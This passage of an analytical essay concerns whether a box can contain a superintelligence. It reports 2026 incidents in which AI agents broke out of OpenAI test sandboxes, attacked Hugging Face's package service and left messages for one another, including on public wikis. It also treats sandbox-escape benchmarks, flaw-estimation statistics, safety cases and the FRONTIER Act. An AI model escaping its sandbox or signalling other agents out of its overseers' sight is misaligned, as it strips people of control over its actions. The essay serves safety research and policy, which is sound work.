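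The agents met all five of the earlier conditions for using a flaw to escape. OpenAI had given them access to the package service. They could experiment on the real target for weeks, and nobody who noticed stopped them in time. The service had a fast internet connection, so the route could carry far more data than the radio leaks researchers have measured from air-gapped computers. OpenAI's sandbox denied the agents hardly any of these advantages, though a box can deny an AI most of them.

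The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident has limited bearing on a box designed to hold a superintelligence. Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, notes that the sandbox's only permitted network path led to the service with the flaws. The sandbox that held Mythos Preview also had a few permitted connections, and none of the agents in these cases crossed an air gap. Designers who cared more about containment than convenience could copy the necessary software into the box beforehand and leave out the connection.

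Babcock and colleagues had doubted that light containment, such as these sandboxes, would hold a superintelligence. In 2026, it did not reliably hold much weaker systems, though heavy containment remains untested.

Someone who expects escape can reasonably answer that the companies that built these sandboxes are also the most likely to build a superintelligence. OpenAI allowed the package service because its agents needed software to do their work, and a more capable AI will probably need more from outside its sandbox. So the incidents may be better evidence of the boxes companies will choose to build than of the best boxes they could build.

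### What commentators concluded

People who studied these events disagree about how easily developers can prevent more of them. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, caused by unusual tests of an unreleased model. Security researchers told her that simple fixes would help companies avoid some of what happened. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring and controls, along with continued work on its models' behaviour, can overcome this type of risk.

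OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that every task has a solution, and to have the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real test.

But most of these measures make attempts rarer or easier to catch without fixing the flaws. If a hundredfold reduction had applied equally to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked it.

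Other executives and safety researchers told Mills they have limited confidence in preventing all such behaviour, because designers would have to anticipate every way an agent might get out. She also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents. There were fewer escapes than that, because the number includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

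Willison concludes that the best models, without additional guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". In the terms used earlier, he puts the probability of discovery, given that a route exists, close to 1. The Hugging Face incident can't establish this, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents overlooked. A fairer test uses flaws planted by the testers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, in which leading models usually escaped through easy, common misconfigurations but did much worse on hard tasks. A few months later, Mythos Preview solved every task at least once.

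The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, is more concerned about messages between agents. Agents in separate sandboxes left one another instructions that changed what the recipients did. Green argues that the same thing could happen among personal AI agents that read shared documents and email, and that these are the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads between computers. Two boxed AIs that share even a minor service may therefore not be separately confined.

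One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". More disclosures followed in September and October, including that OpenAI agents had used public wikis as message boards. Several of these were about events in May, though, before anyone outside the companies had heard the warning.

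## Estimating the chance of a flaw nobody has found

OpenAI tested its sandbox before its agents found a way out, so a clean test result doesn't prove that a box is secure. It is still evidence, and engineers and statisticians have several ways to estimate how strong it is. They developed most of these methods for machines that fail by accident, whereas a superintelligence trying to escape would search for flaws deliberately.

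### Attempts that all failed

Suppose testers try 3,000 times to break out of a box and fail every time. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 3,000 failures would be (1 − p)^3000. That is about 5 percent for p = 0.1 percent, and lower for any higher p. Statisticians would therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 0.1 percent. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that if all n attempts fail, the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

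A limit of 0.1 percent may not be enough, because an AI might try far more often than the testers did. If p really were 0.1 percent, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, just as with 10,000 candidate routes. The true p may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show this. To be 99 percent confident of getting through 10,000 attempts without an escape, the keepers would need p to be about one in a million, according to *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015). By the rule of three, the testers would have to fail about three million times in a row to support that figure.

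The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious limits that account for the assessor's doubts about this assumption. That helps when the tests resemble one another too closely. The problem with a superintelligence is different, because its attempts might not resemble the tests at all. Similarly, if 3,000 passers-by fail to pick a lock, we still know little about whether a locksmith could.

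### Flaws that turned up only once

Besides learning whether they got out, testers usually see how the program behaves along the way, and a second method uses this information. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrowed the method from ecologists, who have long had to estimate how many species they have missed. If many of the insect species in a sample appear only once, the forest probably holds many more that the sample missed, whereas few probably remain to be found if nearly every species appears many times.

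By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about f/n, where n is the number of observations so far and f is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Böhme applied it to a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. The fuzzer tested a widely used library for reading image files. Each path through the library's code counted as a "species", and a path that ended in a crash counted as a separate species.

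| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen only once | Chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

The fuzzer had found no crashes, so the first crash would have been a new species. The last column is therefore also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

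A related formula estimates how many paths remain undiscovered. It squares the number of paths reached exactly once and divides by twice the number reached exactly twice. After a day, the fuzzer had reached 95 paths once and 42 twice, so the estimate was 95^2 / 84, or about 107 more paths. The fuzzer found about 300 more over the next six days, so the estimate was too low by a factor of nearly three, even though the fuzzer had already found almost 95 percent of the week's total.

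As with the rule of three, a tiny chance per attempt may still be too high if there are many attempts. Böhme imagines a client who wants the chance of finding a vulnerability to be no more than one in 100 million per input. Google was then running a fuzzing service that generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for some 50 projects, or about 200 billion each. The client's limit would allow about 2,000 successes a day on each project.

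The more serious limit, which Böhme explains in a footnote, is that the statistics cover only the inputs that this particular fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer that alters image files, for example, cannot test what would happen if the AI telephoned the night guard. The estimate can be accurate about everything the fuzzer might try and still leave out the route a superintelligence would take.

### The probability of perfection

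Both methods estimate how often attempts succeed, but the argument about boxes depends on s, the probability that the box is sound, meaning that no possible attempt would succeed. Engineers who assess safety-critical software use a very similar quantity, the probability of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. The probability of perfection is how strongly an assessor believes, given the evidence, that the software is perfect.

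The probability that a system is perfect has an advantage over a failure rate because it limits the risk over any number of attempts. Someone who is 99 percent confident that a system is perfect can be at least 99 percent confident that it will survive a hundred attempts or a trillion.

The idea came partly from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor on their own. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody claimed it was free of faults. Its designers only had to show that it would fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim of perfection was at least plausible.

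Littlewood and Rushby derive an upper limit on the chance that both systems fail when the reactor needs them:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (P(the complicated one fails) × P(the simple one is imperfect))

C covers causes that could defeat both systems at once, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. For a well-designed pair, the suggested chances are 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for the complicated system and 1 in 100 for the simple one. The limit is then about 2 in 100,000.

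This calculation assumes that the emergencies are a random sample of those that occur in practice. A superintelligence would choose its own, looking for one that the complicated barrier can't handle, and the assessors already presume that one exists. Keepers facing such an attacker should therefore replace the 1 in 1,000 with 1. The limit then rises 500-fold, to about 1 percent, and nearly all the remaining protection comes from the simple barrier. This is a strong reason to include at least one barrier that people can check completely.

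Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a credible range for the chance that a simple, thoroughly analysed system is imperfect. If that range applied to a box, s would be at least 99 percent, but the figures are for small systems with a precisely stated job, and a box also depends on its chips, building and staff. British assessors often reject any claimed failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because they always have some doubt about whether they have understood the whole system.

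Passing tests may do surprisingly little to raise the probability that a system is perfect. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who starts out 50 percent confident that it is. The table shows how confident the assessor should be after a run of tests without a failure, depending on the failure rate they would expect from an imperfect system.

| If the system is imperfect, its failure rate | After 1,000 tests | After 10,000 tests | After 100,000 tests |
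|---|---|---|---|
| Is probably too small for any test to reveal | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Could be anything, with low values more likely | 56% | 78% | 96% |
| Is 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 99.995% | practically 100% |

In the first row, even an infinite number of tests would leave the assessor at 50.5 percent, because a perfect system and one that almost never fails produce the same test results. Zhao and colleagues think a reasonable assessor of ordinary software could usually reject such extreme beliefs and use something closer to the second row.

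That seems right for ordinary software, but the first row fairly naturally describes a box with a single obscure flaw. Random attempts would almost never find the flaw, so the box's failure rate in testing would be close to zero, yet a superintelligence might find the flaw right away.

### A fault tree for containment

Containment of a superintelligence can fail because the AI escapes, but also because its developers never use any containment. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) includes both possibilities in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers use such diagrams for nuclear power plants.

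Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they think rigorous figures would need much more research. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the developers use no containment, and a 30 percent chance that the AI escapes if they do. The total chance of failure is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3), or 44 percent. If engineers improve the box until the chance of escape is 3 percent, the total falls to about 22 percent, almost all of it from the chance that the developers use no containment.

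In the same tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, including that superintelligence is possible and that the AI's goals are unsafe, so the chance of an escape is not the same as the chance of a catastrophe.

A fault tree is only as good as its list of branches. Barrett and Baum suggest that a superintelligence might escape by persuading its gatekeepers, pretending to malfunction or using a method its designers failed to anticipate. An engineer can draw a branch for unanticipated methods but can't use the diagram to choose its probability, and for a superintelligence that branch might matter more than all the others.

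The structure of an estimate can be wrong too. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's growth fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they restate this as requiring both failures. If each failure has an independent 30 percent chance, the chance that containment fails is 51 percent with "or" and 9 percent with "and".

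### When the argument itself may be wrong

A careful estimate can therefore be badly wrong because of a slip in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. An expert who calculates a very low risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

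P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of escape at one in a million. The argument has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of escape is 10 percent. The overall chance of escape is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the 1 percent chance of error multiplied by the 10 percent chance of escape. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change that total.

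Mistaken arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate is probably higher. Ord and his co-authors divide mistakes into three kinds: the theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have miscalculated. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

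Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from a hypothetical kind of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument didn't account for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected figure was still very low.

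*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of an even smaller probability, below 10^−40, that a later collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that number must be vastly greater.

The correction is larger for a boxed superintelligence than for a collider. A mistake in a collider's safety report doesn't make a disaster likely, because nothing in nature is searching for the mistake. A superintelligence would be looking for any flaw that let it escape, so P(X given not A) could be very high. If it were 80 percent instead of 10, the chance of escape in the example would be about 1 in 125.

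Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument for a near-zero risk should raise the estimate, because nearly any alternative figure is higher. This is their reply to the objection that the risk could just as well be lower than stated. They add that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates, and this applies to the claim that an escape route almost certainly exists. Suppose the argument from a large space of actions gives a 99.99 percent chance that a route exists, but the argument has a 30 percent chance of being unsound, in which case the chance of a route is 40 percent. The combined figure is 82 percent. Both sides should therefore distrust their most extreme estimates.

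Keepers can reduce the doubt with a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independent of the other, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. In the original example, the risk would fall from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000. A proof about the software and a strict limit on output might work as the two arguments, since a mistake in one wouldn't necessarily affect the other.

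### HAWK and the limits of expert review

All these methods work less well when a searcher has different ideas from the people who did the testing. In July 2026, for example, AI helped find a weakness in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK's designers, who included researchers at a Dutch university and a national research centre, intended it to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

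The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK for standardization, and experts had reviewed it over two years without finding a serious weakness. Anthropic then had Claude Mythos Preview work on it, guided by a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. The model found and verified a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026).

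The attack roughly halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK.

The experts had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could use it for an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one. Two copies of the model, working together, both explored this idea, and one rejected it as infeasible while the other made it work. Even an able searcher can therefore discard the right idea, so keepers who use a single AI to look for flaws should not be too reassured when it finds none.

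Two years of review was also weaker evidence than it sounds. If serious attacks turn up at random but at a steady average rate, then by the rule of three, two years without one is compatible with an average of up to three every two years.

HAWK is one case, and we hear about it because the attack worked. Anthropic also tried the model on AES, a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and that cryptographers have studied more than almost any other. The model first reported that there was nothing easy to find, but after some encouragement it made the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher is unaffected. This is some evidence that a design can withstand a more capable searcher if enough people have already tried to break it, although Anthropic expects models to keep improving.

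### Whether flaws run out

If a box has a limited number of flaws, people might eventually find and fix them all. One sign that the number is limited would be independent searchers repeatedly finding the same flaws. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, another finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so its 20 are presumably about a third of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 60. The teams have found 40 between them, so about 20 remain.

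This method works only if the teams search independently. If they use the same AI model, both teams might find 15 of the same flaws instead of 10. The estimated total would then fall to 40, and the estimated number of undiscovered flaws would fall from 20 to 5, even though the software has the same number of flaws. The method would be least reliable against a superintelligence that could find kinds of flaws that neither team can.

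Public records show no sign that flaws are running out across software as a whole. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to searches with AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, the records also grew because more organisations are now allowed to issue the official identifiers. Its own count was 57,883 for the first eight months of the year, so the pace seems to have more than doubled in the autumn.

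These totals cover many programs, including new ones, so they are a poor guide to how many flaws remain in any one program. They also don't measure how many flaws are useful to an attacker. According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady at about 1.4 percent. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to consider a flaw's severity score, whether attackers are using it, and whether they can reach it.

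The Firefox browser is a better test, because AI models of different ability searched the same program. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them severe. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271. The searches may have differed in effort and in what they counted, but the more capable model apparently found about 12 times as many vulnerabilities in a browser that the first model had already searched. An estimate of the remaining flaws from the first model's results could easily have been far too low.

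Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. If a much better searcher finds only familiar kinds of flaw, there may not be many strange ones. But this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could find, since Mythos Preview may have been unable to find the strange ones.

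Mozilla also warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, with bugs growing more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. A comment under Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes the warning.

A box could avoid much of this problem, because its developers don't have to keep adding features. Suppose its software starts with 1,000 flaws, each round of searching has a 50 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, and the repairs introduce no new ones. After 10 rounds, about one flaw should remain, and the chance that none does is 38 percent. After 20 rounds, the chance that none remains is 99.9 percent. If the developers added 10 new flaws before each round, the number remaining after each round would level off at about 10, however long they searched.

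It is optimistic to assume that each round finds half of the remaining flaws, since the flaws that survive the early rounds are the hardest to find. If 5 of the original 1,000 are of a kind the searchers can't recognise, no number of rounds will make the box sound.

### 20 percent or 80 percent

Yudkowsky left open whether we could at best be closer to 20 percent or 80 percent confident in a sandbox without a rich output channel, and no calculation can settle the question.

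Suppose the box is sound only if five independent things are true: the software has no usable flaw, the hardware behaves as expected, the designers have thought of every physical channel, the keepers do their jobs, and the output is harmless. A person needs about 96 percent confidence in each to be 80 percent confident in all five. Someone with 72 percent confidence in each should be only about 20 percent confident in the box. So people who disagree widely about the box may disagree much less about its parts, and they can look for evidence on one part at a time.

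The long record of the verified seL4 kernel suggests that engineers can make small pieces of software very nearly perfect, but the 2026 sandbox failures suggest that the people who connect those pieces will leave something open. For a box large enough to run today's most advanced AI, I think 80 percent confidence that the box will hold is too high for now, because nobody has verified the whole of such a machine. A small, slow box that only ever outputs one bit could justify much more confidence than a conversational one, since it gives the AI almost no way to influence its keepers through the permitted channel.

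Keepers could learn more by planting flaws in a copy of the box and measuring how many a searcher finds. Suppose the searcher is an AI that finds 90 percent of the planted flaws, and it then finds nothing in the real box. If the real box had one similar flaw, the AI would probably have found it, so keepers who were 50 percent confident that the box was sound should now be 91 percent confident. But keepers can plant only flaws that they can think of. If the AI would find an unfamiliar flaw only 30 percent of the time, the same result should raise their confidence to just 59 percent.

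A fairer test would use real flaws that nobody knows about yet. Researchers could list 100 systems that the best current AI has tried and failed to break, keep them unchanged, and see how many the next generation of AI breaks. HAWK and Firefox resemble entries on such a list, but nobody selected them in advance, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. If the next generation broke 60 of the 100, the best available AI's failure to find a flaw would deserve little trust, and confidence in a box that relied on such a search should move towards 20 percent. If it broke two or three, and the generation after that did no better, 80 percent would be easier to defend. The results would measure only the step from one generation to the next, and the step from the best available AI to a superintelligence could be much larger.

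## Who should bear the burden of proof

People who can't agree on whether a box is 20 or 80 percent likely to be secure often argue instead about who bears the burden of proof. Some say that whoever runs the box must show that it will contain the AI, while others say that whoever predicts an escape must name the route.

### Why the keepers might have to prove it

Computer security engineers generally put the burden of proof on whoever built the system, because anyone can design something that they can't break themselves. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) illustrates this with a program that accepts 8,000 bits of input and so has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, none of the bad ones will turn up before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may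 be able to construct one. Years of trouble-free use are therefore excellent evidence that the program won't fail by accident, but very weak evidence that it can withstand a deliberate attack.

Coral distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from the rarer skill of finding assumptions that the design can do without. To protect a file of passwords, Amber would encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. Coral would store only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check logins against but cannot feasibly unscramble, so the design no longer depends on nobody reading the file. The equivalent for a box would be to let out only one bit, instead of training the keepers to resist whatever the AI might tell them.

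Coral thinks a system's security rests on "a story about why that system is safe", and she recommends writing down every factual assumption in the story. Evidence against an assumption matters even if it looks harmless. An ordinary programmer who sees an input crash the system may wait for proof that an attacker could use the crash to steal data. Coral would say the crash already proves the designers wrong about how their system works. OpenAI's staff faced similar choices before the break-in at Hugging Face, when they saw signs of trouble in the sandbox but let the tests continue.

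The keepers should also bear the burden of proof because failure may be irreversible. A software company can usually repair a flaw after the first attack, but the keepers of a superintelligence might not be able to.

Some readers doubt that Coral's deeper skill is separate from ordinary paranoia, but the argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on that distinction. A bigger difficulty is that any proof about a physical machine rests on assumptions. If proof had to be beyond all doubt, the keepers could never run anything, so the demand for proof makes sense only if it specifies a numerical level of confidence.

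Coral would also object to relying on the box. She thinks developers should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds something, and an AI looking for a way out is running such a search. On this view, developers must show why the AI would not look for a way out, and keep the box as a second line of defence. This is good advice if developers know how to follow it, but they usually want a box because they have not yet verified what the AI wants.

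### Why the sceptic might have to name a route

The claim that a boxed AI "would think of something" is compatible with anything its keepers might observe. If they remove the network cable, a defender of the claim can reply that the AI would use radio, and if they shield the room, that it would manipulate the staff. If nobody can think of another route, the defender can attribute that to human limitations. Even years without an escape would not refute the claim, since the AI might be waiting.

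The claim also seems to prove too much. It applies equally to an AI that talks freely with its keepers and to one whose only output is a single checked bit, though escape is clearly harder for the second. It also applies to precautions other than boxes, because any method of giving an AI good goals might have an unnoticed flaw. The only policy left would be not to build the AI. MIRI would accept that conclusion, and being unwelcome doesn't make it false. But the argument doesn't help anyone choose between two boxes, because it applies equally to both.

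A careful sceptic can avoid this, as Bob does when he names specific weaknesses in Alice's early boxes but admits that her one-bit box might work.

Critics who must name a specific escape route have to search for plans that a superintelligence would be better at finding. If people could list its best plans, it would not be much better than they are at planning. Critics also can't meet the demand for long, because whenever they name a route, the keepers close it and then point out that nobody can name one that is still open. The keepers could say this after each of a hundred repairs, even though needing that many would be good evidence of further flaws.

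In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander complains about people who dismiss an obviously approaching event as "speculative" until it happens. The complaint is fair about AI sandboxes, since people had warned for years that AI might escape them, though they didn't know which flaw it would use. His complaint would be stronger if he also counted the warnings that didn't come true.

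People who ask to be shown an escape route can reply that an escape may be possible but unlikely. We can't infer how often people overlook a route from the fact that they sometimes do. Anyone who puts the chance of escape at 80 percent needs evidence that supports 80 percent rather than 8 percent, such as the failure rate of similar boxes or a false assumption in the design.

It would be fairer to ask the sceptic which features of the box make failure likely, and what kind of box would change his mind. He could also commit to a prediction, such as how many of the systems that have withstood today's best AI will be broken by the next generation. He can do all this without thinking like a superintelligence, and he could turn out to be wrong.

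### Debate, belief and action

Much of this disagreement comes from using "burden of proof" to mean three different things. The burden of argument is a rule of debate about who loses if nobody says anything more. The prior probability is how likely someone thinks an escape is before examining a particular box. The threshold for action is how unlikely an escape must be before it makes sense to run the AI.

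In a criminal trial, the burden of proof doesn't depend on which side is more likely to be right. The prosecutor has to make the case, so the defendant goes free if both sides stay silent, even if most defendants are guilty. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80 percent likely to be guilty may still have to acquit him, because the law treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than freeing a guilty one.

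The AI's keepers might win a debate because no critic can name an escape route, and they might sincerely believe that the box is 80 percent likely to hold. They could still be wrong to switch on the AI, and their critics could be right to oppose running it, even if it would probably stay inside.

### How unlikely an escape has to be

Let B be the benefit of running the AI in its box, L the loss if it escapes, and p the probability that it does. If people get the benefit either way, running the AI is worth B − pL on average, which is positive only if:

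p < B / L

If an escape would also destroy the benefit, the limit is B / (B + L), which is almost the same as B / L when L is much larger than B.

If the loss from an escape (L) is 10,000 times the benefit of running the AI (B), running it is worthwhile only if the chance of escape is below 1 in 10,000. Estimates of 20 percent and 80 percent are 2,000 and 8,000 times that limit, so people who hold either one should refuse to run the AI. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if L were between 1.25 and 5 times B.

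The starting estimate still affects how much evidence the keepers need. Suppose the AI is certain to find and use any flaw, and each test has a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw that exists. Every test that finds nothing divides the odds of an escape by 10. Someone who starts at 20 percent needs four such results to get below 1 in 10,000, and someone who starts at 80 percent needs only one more.

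This works only if the tests don't share a blind spot. Real tests may well share one, so the keepers' main problem is justifying any figure as low as 1 in 10,000.

The ratio of 10,000 is only an example, and people may disagree about it more than about the box. Someone who thinks an escape could end humanity might consider 10,000 far too low, while someone who expects the AI to cure most diseases might put L at only 10 times B and accept a 10 percent chance of escape.

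Two corrections move the limit in opposite directions. The benefit, B, should include only what running the AI now adds over the best alternative. If a safer design would produce the same cures five years later, B is the value of having them five years sooner. The loss should be an average over all escapes, some of which might do little harm. If only one escape in 100 caused the full loss and the rest caused none, a loss-to-benefit ratio of 10,000 would fall to 100, and the limit would rise to 1 percent.

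The decision-maker may also not be the one who bears the loss. A company that expects to earn $10 billion, and can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, would come out ahead on average if the chance of escape were below 2 percent. Everyone else might lose thousands of times as much.

### When the alternative is the same AI without a box

So far, the alternative has been not to run the AI. The comparison changes if somebody will run it anyway, for example because its owners refuse to wait. The table gives the average result of each choice in multiples of B, again with L at 10,000 times B. It assumes that an unboxed hostile superintelligence would certainly cause the loss.

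| Chance of escape from the box | Don't run the AI | Run it in the box | Run it without a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | +0.9 | −9,999 |
| 20% | 0 | −1,999 | −9,999 |
| 80% | 0 | −7,999 | −9,999 |

In the bottom row, the box fails four times out of five but is still better than no box by 2,000 times B. A high chance of failure is a good reason not to run the AI. But anyone who can't stop it from running should put it in even a box that is very likely to fail, unless the drawbacks of boxing it exceed 2,000 times B.

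However, having a box may make people more willing to run the AI. Suppose running it without a box would certainly cause the loss, and a cautious company has a 10 percent chance of doing so. If the company has a box that fails 30 percent of the time, it becomes 60 percent likely to run the AI, and the total chance of the loss rises from 10 to 18 percent. With the company 60 percent likely to run the AI, the box would reduce the total risk only if it failed less than one time in six.

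### Safety cases and arguments from inability

Some industries assign the burden of proof in advance by requiring a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapts this practice, which six British industries use, to advanced AI. The developer has to make the case, and an evaluator such as a regulator decides whether to accept it.

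They suggest an example threshold of a 0.1 percent chance that the AI causes a catastrophe during the period the case covers, with lower limits for worse outcomes. By the formula above, 0.1 percent would be right if the loss were 1,000 times the benefit. The risks add up across systems, so a regulator who expected to approve many would need a stricter limit for each.

The simplest kind of safety case argues from inability. It claims that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A related argument, which suits a box, claims that the AI could not do so under the restrictions its keepers have imposed. An argument from inability has six steps:

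1. A red team, whose members play the part of the attacker, lists strategies that could lead to a catastrophe.
2. The team designs tasks that the AI would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies.
3. The AI fails the tasks even after developers train it to do them.
4. The developers show that such training reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has.
5. They show that the AI will not gain the missing abilities while people are using it.
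6. They show that the red team is good enough at thinking of strategies, compared with the AI and its users.

Clymer and colleagues warn that the last step could be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. This is the same dispute as the one over named routes. The step is plausible when the AI is worse than its testers at planning, but a superintelligence is by definition better, so the step fails and the other five can't make up for it. Keepers would need an argument that doesn't depend on listing strategies, such as a proof that covers every program the box could run, or a check of every possible message if the output is narrow enough to allow one.

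A safety case can also mislead because its author argues for one side. After the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, an inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would look for possible failures. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both. Independent experts would write a risk case against the developer's safety case, and the evaluators would hear the two sides as if the AI were on trial. Regulators could pay for this work so that the critics had the resources to look for escape routes. Even if the critics found none, the developer would still have to meet the threshold.

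### What the 2026 proposals would require

The most detailed U.S. proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, a co-sponsor cites an AI that had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

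The bill would require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", meaning their procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and to hire an auditor to check that they follow it. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a requirement to publish safety cases, but a safety case goes further, because it argues that a particular system is safe. The bill comes closer to this for the very largest developers, which would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the auditor to a professor who glances at an essay to see that the student has answered the question. The licensed organisation has the harder job of deciding whether the essay's argument is sound.

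Under the bill's standard for adequate precautions, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is essentially p < B / L in words, but the bill sets no fixed numerical threshold.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but the risk must be "foreseeable". A developer could argue that nobody can foresee an escape by a route that nobody can name. If a court accepted this argument, an escape risk would count under the law only if someone could name the route. A court might well reject the argument after the escapes of 2026, since people can foresee an escape without knowing how it will happen.

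The burden of proof shifts to the government when it wants to stop a model. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Until the government acts, the developer decides. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that weighing the costs and benefits should perhaps not be left to companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems. The company that would accept a 2 percent risk to earn $10 billion illustrates the concern. ARI also objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, while a market for outside assessors would take years to develop.

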